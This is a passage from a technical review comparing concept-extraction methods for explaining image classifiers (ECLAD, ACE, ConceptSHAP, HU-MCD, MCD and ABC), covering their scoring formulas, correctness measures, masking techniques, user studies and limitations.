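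The results also depended on the number of clusters. With five, the X, plus sign and asterisk shared a single cluster. With ten, they separated, and with 20 or 50, the letter B split into pieces such as its centre and its surroundings. The pieces of B all kept the highest importance scores, whereas ConceptSHAP would have divided the importance among duplicates.

### From pixel sensitivities to an importance score

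ECLAD's importance score starts with the sensitivity of each pixel. For the pixel at position $(a,b)$ and class $k$, this is

$$s^k_x(a,b)=g^k_x(a,b)\cdot d_x(a,b)$$

where $g^k_x$ contains the gradients of the class score with respect to the same four layers, enlarged and stacked in the same way. A pixel scores highly if its activations are large and increasing them would raise the class score. Unlike TCAV, this takes account of the size of the effect as well as its direction.

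The next step averages the sensitivities over all pixels in a concept's cluster, separately for images of class $k$ and for all other images. The difference between the two averages is the contrastive sensitivity, $\text{CS}^k_c$. ECLAD takes the class for which this difference is largest in size, $k^*$, and divides by the largest value for any concept and class:

$$\text{RI}_c=\frac{\text{CS}^{k^*}_c}{\max_{q,k}\left|\text{CS}^k_q\right|}$$

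The table gives invented average sensitivities towards class B in the AB set.

| Concept | Average in B images | Average in A images | Difference | Relative importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter B | 0.60 | absent | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Plus sign | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Background | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The plus sign raises the score for class B almost equally in both classes, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. The subtraction removes this shared effect. The final division always gives one concept an importance of 1 or −1, even in a network that makes little use of any concept, so the scores rank concepts within one network but can't be compared between networks.

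The score must be calculated separately for each class, so Posada-Moreno and colleagues recommend ECLAD for datasets with fewer than about 20 classes and consider ACE more suitable for those with about 1,000. In *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023), Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues replaced this score with one that needs only a single evaluation per image. The new score measures how a concept affects the differences between all the class scores at once.

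### Two measures of correctness

The first measure, representation correctness, concerns location. For a planted feature $p$ and a concept $c$, it starts with the average distance between their masks over the set of images $E$:

$$\text{DST}_{p,c}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x\in E}\Big[\sum_{i\in p}\text{dist}(i,c)+\sum_{j\in c}\text{dist}(j,p)\Big]$$

Every pixel of the feature contributes its distance to the nearest pixel of the concept, and every pixel of the concept contributes its distance to the nearest pixel of the feature. A concept is "aligned" if its closest planted feature is one that decides the label and the distance is below a threshold. All other concepts are unaligned. Representation correctness is the average distance over the set of aligned concepts $C_a$, with a minus sign so that higher is better and 0 is perfect:

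$$\text{RC}=-\frac{1}{|C_a|}\sum_{c\in C_a}\text{DST}_{p_c,c}$$

Importance correctness compares the importance scores $I_c$ of the aligned concepts with those of the unaligned concepts, $C_u$:

$$\text{IC}=\frac{1}{\max_c|I_c|}\left(\frac{1}{|C_a|}\sum_{c\in C_a}|I_c|-\frac{1}{|C_u|}\sum_{c\in C_u}|I_c|\right)$$

It is 1 if all aligned concepts have the maximum importance and all others have none. It is negative if the irrelevant concepts have higher scores on average.

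For example, in an image with a single row of pixels, a letter covers pixels 3 to 5 and one concept covers pixels 4 to 7. The letter's pixel 3 is 1 away from the concept, and the concept's pixels 6 and 7 are 1 and 2 away from the letter, so the distance is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. A second concept covers only pixel 4. The letter's pixels 3 and 5 are each 1 away from it, so the distance is 2. If both concepts are aligned, representation correctness is −(4 + 2)/2 = −3. If their importance scores are 1.0 and 0.6, and two background concepts score 0.3 and 0.1, importance correctness is the difference between the two means, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

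Neither measure directly penalises a method for missing a planted feature. Representation correctness averages only over aligned concepts, so a method that finds B precisely and never finds A can still score 0. A poorly placed concept also drops out of the average once it crosses the threshold. The distances are sums over pixels, so large features tend to produce larger penalties than small ones, and values for different image sets are not directly comparable.

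### Where ACE and ConceptSHAP went wrong

Posada-Moreno and colleagues trained five architectures with 20 random seeds each. They describe one ResNet-34, trained on the AB set, in detail.

| Method | Letter A | Letter B | Plus sign | Importance scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLAD | Found | Found | Found | High for B, near 0 for the plus sign and background |
| ACE | Mixed with background | Found | Found | Unreliable for both letters and background |
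| ConceptSHAP | Missed | Found twice | Missed | Low for some letter concepts, high for some irrelevant ones |

Some of ACE's errors probably began when it cut the images into segments. The letter B is plain green with a clear border, which suits SLIC, while the A has a cork texture on a background that looks like orange peel. Many of ACE's concepts were fragments of this background. ACE also made an error when grouping the segments, combining the letter A with random background patches in one cluster.

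ConceptSHAP doesn't cut images, so its errors have other causes. If an image without a B must contain an A, a concept for B is enough to recover every answer. Optimizing for completeness then does little to favor finding A, and nothing to favor finding the plus sign. The high scores for irrelevant concepts are harder to explain. Posada-Moreno and colleagues suggest that training led to a shortcut or that Shapley values work poorly for concepts that carry the same information. Alternatively, late-layer positions beside the letter may also respond to it, so a concept that seems to show background could still identify the class.

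For the wider comparison, the paper plots the scores for three datasets and describes how the methods rank.

| Dataset | Location of the concepts | Importance scores |
|---|---|---|
| AB | ACE did well on B, ECLAD on A | ECLAD generally best |
| CO | ECLAD did better on the right-hand side that distinguishes O from C | ECLAD generally best |
| Leather photographs with marked defects | ACE did well because the defects have clear borders | ECLAD generally best |

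Overall, ECLAD and ACE located the features about equally well, and ConceptSHAP was consistently worse, partly because of its lower resolution. It used only the last of the four layers, where each position in a ResNet's 7 × 7 grid corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, while distances were measured in single pixels.

ECLAD's advantage is mainly in the importance scores, but the paper is inconsistent about how widely it holds. ECLAD is ahead in all experiments according to the list of main findings, but in most combinations of dataset and network according to the detailed discussion.

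The leather result can be consistent with the SPACE study, even though at most 15% of ACE's concepts for leather showed the defect there. Representation correctness ignores unaligned concepts, so a few of ACE's concepts can locate a defect accurately while most of the others show plain leather.

### Settings that may have favoured ECLAD

For ACE, Posada-Moreno and colleagues used the layer just before the final classification, whereas the original ACE used an earlier one. In a ResNet, this restricts each CAV's TCAV score to 0 or 1, as it probably did in the SPACE study. They measured importance as the absolute value of 2 × TCAV − 1, so scores of 0 and 1 both count as fully important. A background concept whose CAV has a slight but consistent effect on the class score would therefore get the maximum importance. They blame ACE's scoring errors on TCAV's disregard for the size of an effect,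 which is a fair criticism, but their choice of layer makes the problem much worse.

ACE also used only 20 images per class, while ECLAD used up to 200. For ConceptSHAP, the two constants that steer the search towards interpretable and distinct concepts were 0.0000001 and 0.0000002. Yeh and colleagues had used 0.1 for their own simple shapes. Posada-Moreno and colleagues chose their values after trying a wide range, but constants this small have almost no effect unless their code scales the terms differently. This could explain why ConceptSHAP found B twice.

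The comparison also varies cutting, grouping and scoring together. Applying ECLAD's importance score to ACE's clusters would have shown how much of the gap comes from scoring alone.

### Retinas and cast metal

The team also applied ECLAD to two sets of real images, this time judging the concepts by eye. In a network that grades eye damage from diabetes, the top concepts showed tiny bulges in blood vessels (importance 1.0), fatty deposits (0.8) and thin vessels (0.7). Specialists use similar signs, but they also look for large haemorrhages, which no concept specifically showed.

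In a network that inspects cast metal parts, the most important concept covered pinholes, scratches and deformed edges. Well-formed inner edges scored 0.49 for importance and the background scored 0.0. ECLAD returned a background cluster, as ACE often does, but ranked it last. Because a single cluster contained all the defects, the result doesn't show whether the network relies on each kind. A network that had learned to recognise only scratches well might still produce a similar cluster.

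### Does the network use the planted features?

A planted feature can serve as ground truth only if the network relies on it. Posada-Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that their measures assume this and that networks often learn shortcuts instead. To reduce this risk, they use simple tasks, balance irrelevant elements between the classes, train until performance stops improving, and use results from 100 networks per dataset. The balancing is the most useful of these safeguards. Because the plus sign is equally common in both classes, a network that classifies the images accurately must be using something about the letters.

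A network need not use every planted feature, however. Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2025), in *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts*, call planted features a surrogate for the truth. They reason that a network with N classes, each with its own feature, needs at least N − 1 of those features. With two letters, one is enough, since the network can classify an image as "A" whenever it finds no B. The ResNet-34 may have worked this way, because the concept for A is not among the concepts the ECLAD paper lists as important.

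If a network uses only B, a method that correctly assigns an importance of 1 to B and 0 to A averages 0.5 across its aligned concepts, so its importance correctness can't exceed 0.5. A method that wrongly assigns 1 to both letters could get a perfect score of 1.

Some networks also used a feature in an unexpected place. In the CO set, one ResNet-18 had a concept for the gap on the right of the C, which doesn't overlap the letter. A measure of overlap would give this concept the same score as a patch in a far corner. Posada-Moreno and colleagues chose a distance measure partly because it stays small for a concept next to the letter.

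The measures also don't show which property of a letter a network recognises, only which part of the image it uses. The B in the AB set is always green, so a network might recognise the colour and ignore the shape, and the mask would be the same. Posada-Moreno and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the ground truth is valid either way.

The ECLAD paper reports no direct test of what individual networks used, although generated images would make such a test easy. For example, removing both letters would show whether a network answers "A" only because there is no B. Recolouring the B would separate the effect of its colour from that of its shape.

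### Matching features or tracking importance

The two measures can also favour different clustering algorithms. In the CENDRe study of networks that classify signals over time, Holzapfel and colleagues planted shapes such as squares and triangles in artificial signals and compared three ways of grouping the activations: k-means with a preset number of clusters, CENDRe's own silhouette-guided merging, and HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that can find clusters of differing density. The scores are revised versions of the two correctness measures, and higher is better for both.

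| Grouping | Match with planted features | Importance correctness |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Silhouette-based selection | 0.651 | 0.792 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.633 | 0.858 |

The order reverses between the two columns. Part of k-means's lead in the first column arises because Holzapfel and colleagues tried five numbers of clusters and reported the one with the best match. They also suggest that the networks used only part of each shape, such as the corners of a square. If so, a cluster covering the whole square would match the planted feature better than one covering only the corners, even though the second is closer to what influences the prediction.

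## HU-MCD: object masks instead of superpixels

Human-Understandable Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (HU-MCD) is designed to find concepts that people recognise and that describe the network accurately. It combines parts of earlier methods. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025).

They considered ACE's concepts promising for human readers but doubted its importance scores, because ACE adds filler around segments, rescales them, and discards some without measuring the loss. MCD, by Vielhaben and colleagues, calculates importance from the network's own weights, but its blocky regions often don't follow the outlines of objects. HU-MCD keeps MCD's calculation and takes its regions from SAM.

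### From a photograph to masked segments

The experiments use HU-MCD to explain a ResNet-50 on ten ImageNet classes, including airliner, zebra, police van and tailed frog. For each class, HU-MCD runs SAM on 400 training images. SAM's masks can nest, so HU-MCD keeps the finest segmentation of each image. It also ignores masks that cover less than 1% of the image, or about 500 pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

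Each segment then has to pass through the network. Surrounding it with filler can change the network's response, as the skin cancer study and Jain and colleagues found. HU-MCD therefore uses layer masking, which Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, designed so that a CNN processes only the visible part of an image. A mask of ones and zeros marks the pixels that belong to the segment, and it travels through the network alongside the image. For a layer $g$ with filters of $k \times k$ pixels, the step is

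$$(x,m)\ \longrightarrow\ \big(g(\text{Pad}_k(x,m)),\ \text{MaxPool}_k(m)\big)$$

The padding step erases everything outside the mask $m$, then fills a border around the segment to avoid a sharp edge that the filters would respond to. Each empty pixel next to the segment takes the average of its visible neighbours, so a pixel with neighbours of 90, 100 and 110 becomes 100. After the layer runs, MaxPool updates the mask. An output position stays visible if its filter window contained at least one visible pixel, and all other positions are erased before the next layer.

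Near the end, the network averages each filter's grid. With layer masking, it averages only over the visible positions. If a segment occupies 6 of 49 positions, the network divides the sum by 6 rather than 49, so the segment doesn't get weak activations merely because it is small.

With this technique, a ResNet-50 kept its ImageNet accuracy above 70% when Balasubramanian and Feizi removed up to half of each image in random 16 × 16 patches. The technique requires no retraining, whereas the need to retrain was the main drawback of the random cutout that Sauter and colleagues used. Vision transformers were still more robust to missing regions.

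Grobrügge and colleagues made one change, starting the masking after the first layer so that this layer processes the full image. SAM's masks follow the edges of objects closely, so padding a well-outlined tyre with its own dark colour before that layer would remove the contrast that makes it look round. The first layer of a ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 filters, which take in a narrow strip of the surroundings, enough to register an edge.

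That strip causes a problem for backgrounds. A mask of the sky has a hole in the shape of the aeroplane, and Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that the shape of a mask can reveal the class of the hidden object. HU-MCD therefore shrinks any mask that covers more than 25% of the image. Its designers describe this as a pragmatic solution rather than a flawless one. The rule goes by size alone, so a retriever that fills a third of the photograph loses some of its outline, and a small patch of sky can still reveal the outline of the ship next to it.

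### Grouping segments by direction

Each segment is now a point in the 2,048-dimensional activation space of the last hidden layer. Like MCD, HU-MCD groups these points with sparse subspace clustering instead of k-means. This algorithm groups points that share a linear subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin.

The difference matters when the same pattern appears at different strengths. Suppose three segments show stripes, with activations (1, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 8), and three show wheels, with (2, 1), (4, 2) and (8, 4). With k = 2, the best k-means solution puts the four weakest segments in one cluster and the two strongest in the other, so both clusters mix stripes with wheels. But the stripe segments all lie on one line through the origin, and the wheel segments all lie on another.

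Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, find such subspaces by rebuilding every point from as few other points as possible. The stripe segment (2, 4) is half of (4, 8), so one other stripe segment is enough, whereas no multiple of a wheel segment would work. Finding the smallest possible set is too slow in general, so they minimise the sum of the absolute weights instead:

$$\min_{c_i}\ \|c_i\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i = Yc_i,\quad c_{ii}=0$$

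The matrix $Y$ contains all the points, $c_i$ lists the weights that rebuild point $y_i$, and the condition $c_{ii}=0$ prevents a point from rebuilding itself. The algorithm links points $i$ and $j$ with strength $|c_{ij}|+|c_{ji}|$. Spectral clustering then divides the resulting graph where the links are weak.

The user still has to supply the number of clusters. HU-MCD bases it on the average number of segments per image, which gives 11 clusters for airliners and 20 for police vans, and counts a cluster as a concept if it has more than 50 segments. The number of clusters therefore varies by class, unlike ACE's fixed 25, but the number of segments in one image may not match the number of patterns across images. For example, two wheels and four windows add six segments but might need only two clusters. Vans in five different liveries might need five clusters without adding any segments per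 image.

In the last step, PCA finds the main directions within each cluster. The concept is the subspace these directions span, unlike a CAV, which is a single direction. In Vielhaben and colleagues' experiments with MCD, concepts had 44 dimensions on average. They needed 147 one-dimensional PCA concepts per class to cover as much of the class weights as about five of these larger ones.

### How the class score splits

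Only linear steps follow the last hidden layer. If $\phi$ is the list of activations after averaging over positions, the score for a class is $w\cdot\phi+b$, where $w$ contains one weight per activation and $b$ is a constant. MCD adds one more subspace to the $n$ concepts, which contains every direction perpendicular to all of them. The activations then split into one part per concept and a remainder:

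$$\phi=\phi^1+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^n+\phi^\perp$$

Multiplying both sides by $w$ and adding $b$ splits the class score in the same way:

$$w\cdot\phi+b=\sum_{l=1}^{n} w\cdot\phi^l+w\cdot\phi^\perp+b$$

The term $w\cdot\phi^l$ is the contribution of concept $l$. Vielhaben and colleagues call this decomposition a completeness relation. It is unique only if no direction in one concept's subspace is a linear combination of directions from the other concepts' subspaces. They assume only that no two subspaces overlap, which is slightly too weak. Three different lines in one plane meet that condition, but a point in the plane can still be split among them in many ways. This is unlikely to matter much, because the concepts take up only a few hundred of the 2,048 dimensions.

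In a layer with three activations, an image with $\phi=(3,2,1)$ and a class with $w=(2,1,-1)$ give a score of 6 + 2 − 1 = 7, leaving out the constant. If concept A is the direction (1, 0, 0) and concept B is (1, 1, 0), the activations split into (1, 0, 0) for A, (2, 2, 0) for B and a remainder of (0, 0, 1), which contribute 2, 6 and −1 to the score. The table compares this choice of directions with two others.

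| Direction of A | Direction of B | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 6 | −1 | 7 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 6 | 2 | −1 | 7 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | −1 | 6 | 7 |

Every row adds up to 7, but so would the rows for any other choice of directions, even random ones. The exact sum is therefore no evidence that the concepts are good. The remainder is more informative. In the third row it makes up most of the score, so these two concepts miss most of what produced it.

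The first two rows have the same remainder, but A's contribution rises from 2 to 6 when only its partner changes. A concept's contribution therefore depends on which other concepts are in the set, and we can't tell from the remainder which of the two splits is the better explanation.

HU-MCD runs each masked segment through the network separately, and the sum exactly equals that segment's score. But the segments' scores need not combine into the score of the full photograph, because earlier layers respond to neighbouring parts together. MCD avoids this problem by running the whole image once and splitting the activations at each position.

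### Measuring the remainder

To measure the remainder for a whole class, Vielhaben and colleagues split the weights in the same way and calculate

$$\eta=1-\frac{|w^\perp|^2}{|w|^2}$$

where $w^\perp$ is the part of the weight vector outside all the concepts. In the first two rows of the table, $w^\perp$ is (0, 0, −1) and the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. In the third it is 1 − 4/6, or 0.33. For HU-MCD's ten classes, the scores ranged from 0.65 for airliners to 0.79 for police vans.

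MCD's score measures only how much of the weight vector the concepts cover, so a score of 0.79 does not mean that they preserve 79% of the network's accuracy, as it roughly would with Yeh and colleagues' completeness score. MCD's score avoids the trained mapping that can make poor concepts look complete, but it also counts directions in which the activations hardly vary and which therefore have little effect on any prediction.

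It also rises with the number of dimensions. A random subspace with $D$ of the 2,048 dimensions covers a share of $D/2048$ on average. MCD reached 0.5 with about five concepts of 44 dimensions each, or roughly 210 dimensions, where a random subspace would reach about 0.10. That is good evidence that its concepts are better than chance. HU-MCD uses more concepts, and if 15 of them also averaged 44 dimensions, a random subspace of the same size would score about 0.32. A score of 0.67 would then be less impressive than it looks. The HU-MCD results list the number of clusters for each class but not the number of dimensions, which this comparison requires.

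Completeness scores are also hard to compare across networks. For the class "beach wagon", five MCD concepts scored 0.89 with one ResNet-50 and 0.49 with another trained using a newer procedure. The second network was slightly more accurate on the ten test classes, 84% against 80%. Vielhaben and colleagues interpret its lower completeness as a sign that its activation space is too rich for a few concepts to cover.

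### Completeness as reconstruction

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes MCD, ACE and several other methods as an encoder that turns activations into concept values and a decoder that turns those values back into activations. In MCD, the encoder splits the activations into parts and the decoder adds them up. With the remainder included, this rebuilds the activations exactly. Because the final step of the network is linear, the parts' contributions to the output also add up exactly.

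The framework is more useful when the reconstruction is imperfect, for example because a method drops the remainder. Kůr and colleagues prove that

$$\text{MCE}\le\text{FE}\le L\cdot\text{RE}$$

The reconstruction error RE measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The fidelity error FE measures how much the network's output changes when it uses the rebuilt activations. The model completeness error MCE is the smallest output error that any function of the concept values could achieve. The constant $L$ is an upper bound on how much the rest of the network can magnify a difference in activations. For a single class score after a linear step, $L$ is the length of $w$.

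In the first row of the example, dropping the remainder changes the activations from (3, 2, 1) to (3, 2, 0), an error of 1. The length of $w$ is √6, or about 2.45, so the score can change by at most 2.45, and here it changes by 1.

Kůr and colleagues tested five other discovery methods, including PCA and k-means, on a ResNet-50, and found that the output error was about a quarter of the bound at the last layer and about a tenth one stage earlier. They also trained new functions to predict the outputs directly from the concept values, which reduced the error by at most about 9%. So for these methods, decoding the concepts and using the original network came close to the best result they could find.

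Unlike Yeh and colleagues' score, their measure compares the recovered output with the network's own output instead of the true labels. It also averages over real images, so directions in which the activations barely vary have little effect on it. Kůr and colleagues say explicitly that none of these guarantees shows whether people can understand the concepts.

### A harder test with people

Grobrügge and colleagues tested that with 41 online participants, who each answered 15 questions, five for each of three methods. Each question showed one image with a region highlighted, next to example images for five concepts from the same class. Participants chose the concept the region belonged to. They also marked which of the five concepts were recognisable and described those in one or two words.

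| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Recognisable concepts | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Recognisable and with a description not repeated in the same question | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The percentages correspond to 144, 88 and 64 correct answers out of 205 each, so HU-MCD's lead is too large to be due to chance. MCD did so badly at matching because several of its concepts for a class often looked alike. Participants recognised half of its concepts but gave similar descriptions to different ones.

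The accuracy expected from guessing is less clear. The researchers put it at 20%, but participants could select up to three concepts, or none, to express doubt. If an answer counted as correct whenever one of the three was right, guessing would succeed more often. The study also excluded people who scored below 20%, which raises the averages somewhat. Neither point affects the ranking of the three methods, since every participant saw all of them.

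The study doesn't separate the effects of HU-MCD's changes. Grobrügge and colleagues credit SAM for the clearer concepts, because people drew or corrected many of the outlines it was trained on. That is plausible, but HU-MCD also changed the masking and the number of clusters, and no participant saw concepts made by combining SAM masks with ACE's other steps.

### Why ACE scored 99% and 43%

In ACE's own study, people found the intruder among six images 99% of the time. This is compatible with the result of the matching task because the two tasks measure different things. An intruder is easy to find if the other five images look alike, and ACE makes this likely by trimming its clusters. The matching task also requires each concept to differ from four others in the same class.

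Duplicate concepts lower scores in the matching task but not in the intruder task. ACE's three ocean concepts, for example, would each pass an intruder test if the odd image showed something other than water. But if all three were options in a matching question, a person who recognised the sea would still have to guess between them, and would be right a third of the time.

Guessing succeeds about as often in both tasks if people choose one option, so it can't explain the difference. The studies also used different networks and classes, which could account for part of the gap. ACE's low share of recognisable concepts challenges its earlier results more directly. In the original test of meaningfulness, people only had to prefer a concept to a set of random segments, whereas here they judged whether it was recognisable at all.

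### Deletion, insertion and masking

To test the importance scores, Grobrügge and colleagues deleted and inserted concepts in 500 validation images, 50 per class. HU-MCD did better than ACE and MCD in both tests, though MCD did about as well at some points on the insertion curve. ACE's insertion results were close to those from inserting concepts in random order.

The comparison put ACE at a disadvantage because HU-MCD and MCD ranked the concepts separately for each image, while ACE used one TCAV ranking for the whole class. The tests covered only concepts that appeared in at least 75% of images, and HU-MCD left out segments that resembled the remainder more than any concept. Rare patterns and patterns that fit no concept were therefore unlikely to affect the result.

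A single concept that covers the whole object also scores well on deletion tests. Vielhaben and colleagues saw this with two versions of MCD that used perpendicular concepts, where accuracy stopped falling after the first deletion. HU-MCD reduces this risk by favoring finely divided masks, but SAM sometimes outlines an animal as one piece. Vielhaben and colleagues also avoided the insertion test because a mostly hidden image is so unlike a real photograph.

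Another experiment replaced layer masking with grey filler and repeated both tests. HU-MCD did worse with filler, whether the segments kept their original size or filled the frame as in ACE. The two filler versions performed about equally, which surprised the researchers, since a small segment at its original size leaves most of the input grey. They conclude that losing scale and aspect ratio must also hurt performance. This experiment gives the clearest evidence that any single component of HU-MCD helps, but it concerns the importance scores, not whether people understand the concepts.

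### Human hands and tailed frogs

One of the concepts for "tailed frog" showed human hands, probably because people hold these small animals up to the camera. A network that learned to use the hands might miss a frog on a rock or mistake a picture of somebody's palm for one of a frog. SAM outlines objects like hands well, whereas SLIC might split a hand into fingers and shadows.

As with ACE's background clusters, the cluster alone doesn't show that the network relies on hands. The hands' contribution adds evidence because it comes from the weights the network uses. A large positive value would mean that activations in this subspace raise the frog score. Grobrügge and colleagues suggest measuring contributions to find biases, but they discuss the hands only as an example and don't test whether the network depends on them.

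Even a large contribution would leave some doubt, because the "hands" subspace may have dozens of dimensions, and some could respond to frog skin or to any smooth, rounded surface. The contribution could also change if the set of other concepts changed, as A's did in the numerical example. A more direct check would be to replace the hand with a leaf in the same photographs and compare the class scores.

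### Textures, colours and subtypes

In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) argue that HU-MCD struggles with textures, colours and subtypes of objects. They say it typically finds broad concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky". Their method finds narrower ones, including "commercial airplanes", "military aircraft" and "jets", as well as states such as "landing" and "flying".

ConceptScope uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. It is trained to rebuild the original activations while keeping most features at zero. Choi and Lim trained it on CLIP, a network that links images with text, and turned 1,024 activations into 32,768 possible features, of which they kept 3,103 after filtering. HU-MCD assigns each segment to one concept, but in ConceptScope each patch of an image can activate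 several features, so a striped red shirt can count as red, striped and a shirt.

The objection is partly convincing because, as with Explain Any Concept, some textures may never have a mask of their own. Subtypes could still form separate clusters if the network represents them differently, but 11 clusters for airliners leave little room for this. A single broad subspace called "wing" may then cover wings of different colours and types. These differences would still count towards completeness and could account for much of the wing's contribution, but a user looking at the examples would not know that.

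Choi and Lim's examples are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the two methods weren't run on the same network. ConceptScope uses CLIP's activations to describe what is in a dataset. Even if CLIP separates military from commercial aircraft, a ResNet-50 might not. HU-MCD's results also came from a single class, "airliner", where military aircraft should be rare. ConceptScope was also better at detecting objects (an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect) than textures (0.57), although it beat two caption-based methods on both.

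They also write that HU-MCD has no formal way to quantify how a concept relates to the class. This is only partly right, because HU-MCD splits the class weights to score every concept's role in the classification. However, it doesn't distinguish essential features from misleading associations. ConceptScope attempts to do this by hiding either the concept or everything else, then measuring how well the image still fits the class name.

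A user could search for specific textures or subtypes by name with SAM 3, but would need to check its masks. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, edited images to make objects look misleading, for example by painting a giraffe pattern on a suitcase. Models such as SAM 3 often outlined the object accurately even when the prompt named the wrong thing. HU-MCD doesn't have this particular problem because it uses the original SAM and doesn't prompt it with names.

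### Do human outlines hide the network's own groups?

Vielhaben and colleagues chose not to push MCD's concepts towards human ones. They warned that doing so when explaining a trained network could make it appear more interpretable than it is. They accepted that non-experts might find the results confusing, since a network probably doesn't rely entirely on features that people would choose.

HU-MCD goes partway in the direction they warned about. The network still determines which segments are similar, so the clusters are not purely human categories, but SAM determines what can be a segment. If a ResNet-50 treats the boundary between a ship's hull and the water as one pattern, SAM will probably put the hull and the water in different segments. Small details such as a van's emergency light can fall below the 1% limit.

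This makes MCD's poor result in the user study difficult to interpret. Its concepts may be hard to tell apart because MCD groups the activations badly, or because the network's patterns overlap in ways that people find confusing. In the second case, HU-MCD's concepts would be clearer partly because they leave out the confusing patterns. The study measured only how well people understood the concepts, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

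Between 21% and 35% of the squared length of the class weights lay outside HU-MCD's concepts. This remainder is only a partial check on the masks, because it could contain patterns that don't follow object outlines but also directions that hardly matter. A fairer test would give MCD and HU-MCD the same total number of dimensions on the same network and compare how accurately each recovers the class scores of new photographs. If HU-MCD did clearly worse, its masks would be excluding something the network uses.

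## Activation-Based Concepts: letting the network choose the segments

HU-MCD gets its segments from SAM, so human outlines limit the patterns it can find. Activation-Based Concepts (ABC) uses the network's activations to decide where to cut the image. *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* (Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier methods cut images without regard to where the network responds. ACE follows changes in colour, and CRAFT cuts random squares. Either method can split a pattern the network responds to as a whole, or collect regions that have little effect on the network.

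### From feature maps to rectangles

ABC starts with 500 images of a class and the last convolutional layer of a CNN. In VGG-16, that layer has 512 filters. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map, and many of these maps have high values in the same place.

For each image, ABC discards the maps that are zero everywhere and groups the rest with agglomerative clustering, which starts with every map on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. The silhouette score determines the number of groups. ABC then averages the maps in each group, leaving three to eight per image. For a photograph of a volcano, one averaged map might have high values at the summit and another in the sky.

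ABC turns each averaged map into one rectangular patch:

1. It marks the highest 5% of the values as active. On a 14 × 14 map, that is about ten of the 196 positions.
2. It applies SLIC to the averaged map instead of the photograph, at three resolutions.
3. It keeps the segment that best combines a large active area with a high proportion of active positions. A segment with nine active positions out of 15 would probably beat one with ten out of 80, although the paper gives no formula for the trade-off.
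4. It crops the rectangle around that segment from the original photograph.

The cuts therefore follow changes in activation. A wheel with a dark tyre and a bright hub can stay in one piece if the same filters respond to both. The method also produces at most eight candidates per image, compared with up to 145 for ACE.

Each patch then passes through the network at its own size and shape. Convolutional layers can slide their filters over an input of any size, and only the final layers of some networks need a fixed size. Averaging each feature map gives one number per filter. ABC therefore doesn't have to pad or enlarge patches, so a tall, narrow tower keeps its proportions.

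Rectangles have drawbacks too. Their corners include surroundings that a close outline would leave out. Convolutional layers also usually add zeros around the edge of their input, which affects small patches more. A 48 × 48 pixel patch gives a 3 × 3 grid in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, and eight of the nine positions lie on the border. Small patches could therefore end up close together in activation space partly because of their size.

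### Choosing, dropping and merging concepts

ABC finds patterns across images using non-negative matrix factorisation instead of k-means. This approximates each patch's activations as a weighted sum of a few shared patterns, with no negative weights. Each pattern is a candidate concept, and a patch can belong to several to different degrees.

ABC represents a concept by the 50 patches with the highest weights for it. It measures how alike they are by their average cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two activation vectors after rescaling both to length 1. For $N$ patches with activations $a_i$, the internal similarity is

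$$\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{a_i\cdot a_j}{|a_i|\,|a_j|}$$

Bianchi and colleagues try every number of concepts from 7 to 20 and keep the number that gives the highest average internal similarity. The user doesn't have to choose a number, but the measure doesn't penalise duplicate concepts. If the factorisation splits one pattern into two equally tight halves, the average stays high, whereas a silhouette score would fall.

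ABC therefore cleans up the list. It drops any concept with an internal similarity below 0.5. For each remaining concept, it computes a CAV by subtracting the average activations of 500 random images from the average activations of the concept's patches. If two CAVs have a cosine similarity above 0.85, the user can merge their concepts. This left 4 to 12 concepts per class.

Bianchi and colleagues set both thresholds by looking at the results and acknowledge that they have no systematic way to choose them. The same values may not suit another network. Activations in these CNNs are never negative, so even unrelated patches usually have a similarity above zero, and how far above depends on the network and layer. A threshold of 0.5 could therefore be strict for one network and lenient for another.

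### Volcanoes, clouds and smoke

The class "volcano" in VGG-16 shows both steps. One concept's patches had so little in common that it was hard to tell what they represented. Its internal similarity was below 0.5, so ABC dropped it. Two other concepts showed clouds and smoke. Their CAVs were the most similar pair in the class, with a similarity above the 0.85 threshold, so ABC merged them. ACE has no merging step, so its list could include three kinds of ocean.

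Merging concepts can also hide a useful distinction. Smoke is evidence of an eruption, while clouds can appear above any mountain. Little was lost here because both concepts already mixed smoke and clouds. But if one had shown only smoke and the other only clouds, a developer would want to know which of them raised the volcano score.

For "traffic light", the most similar pair showed the lights at two levels of zoom. ABC keeps patches at their original size, which may have contributed to this split, since ACE enlarges segments partly to match the same object at different sizes.

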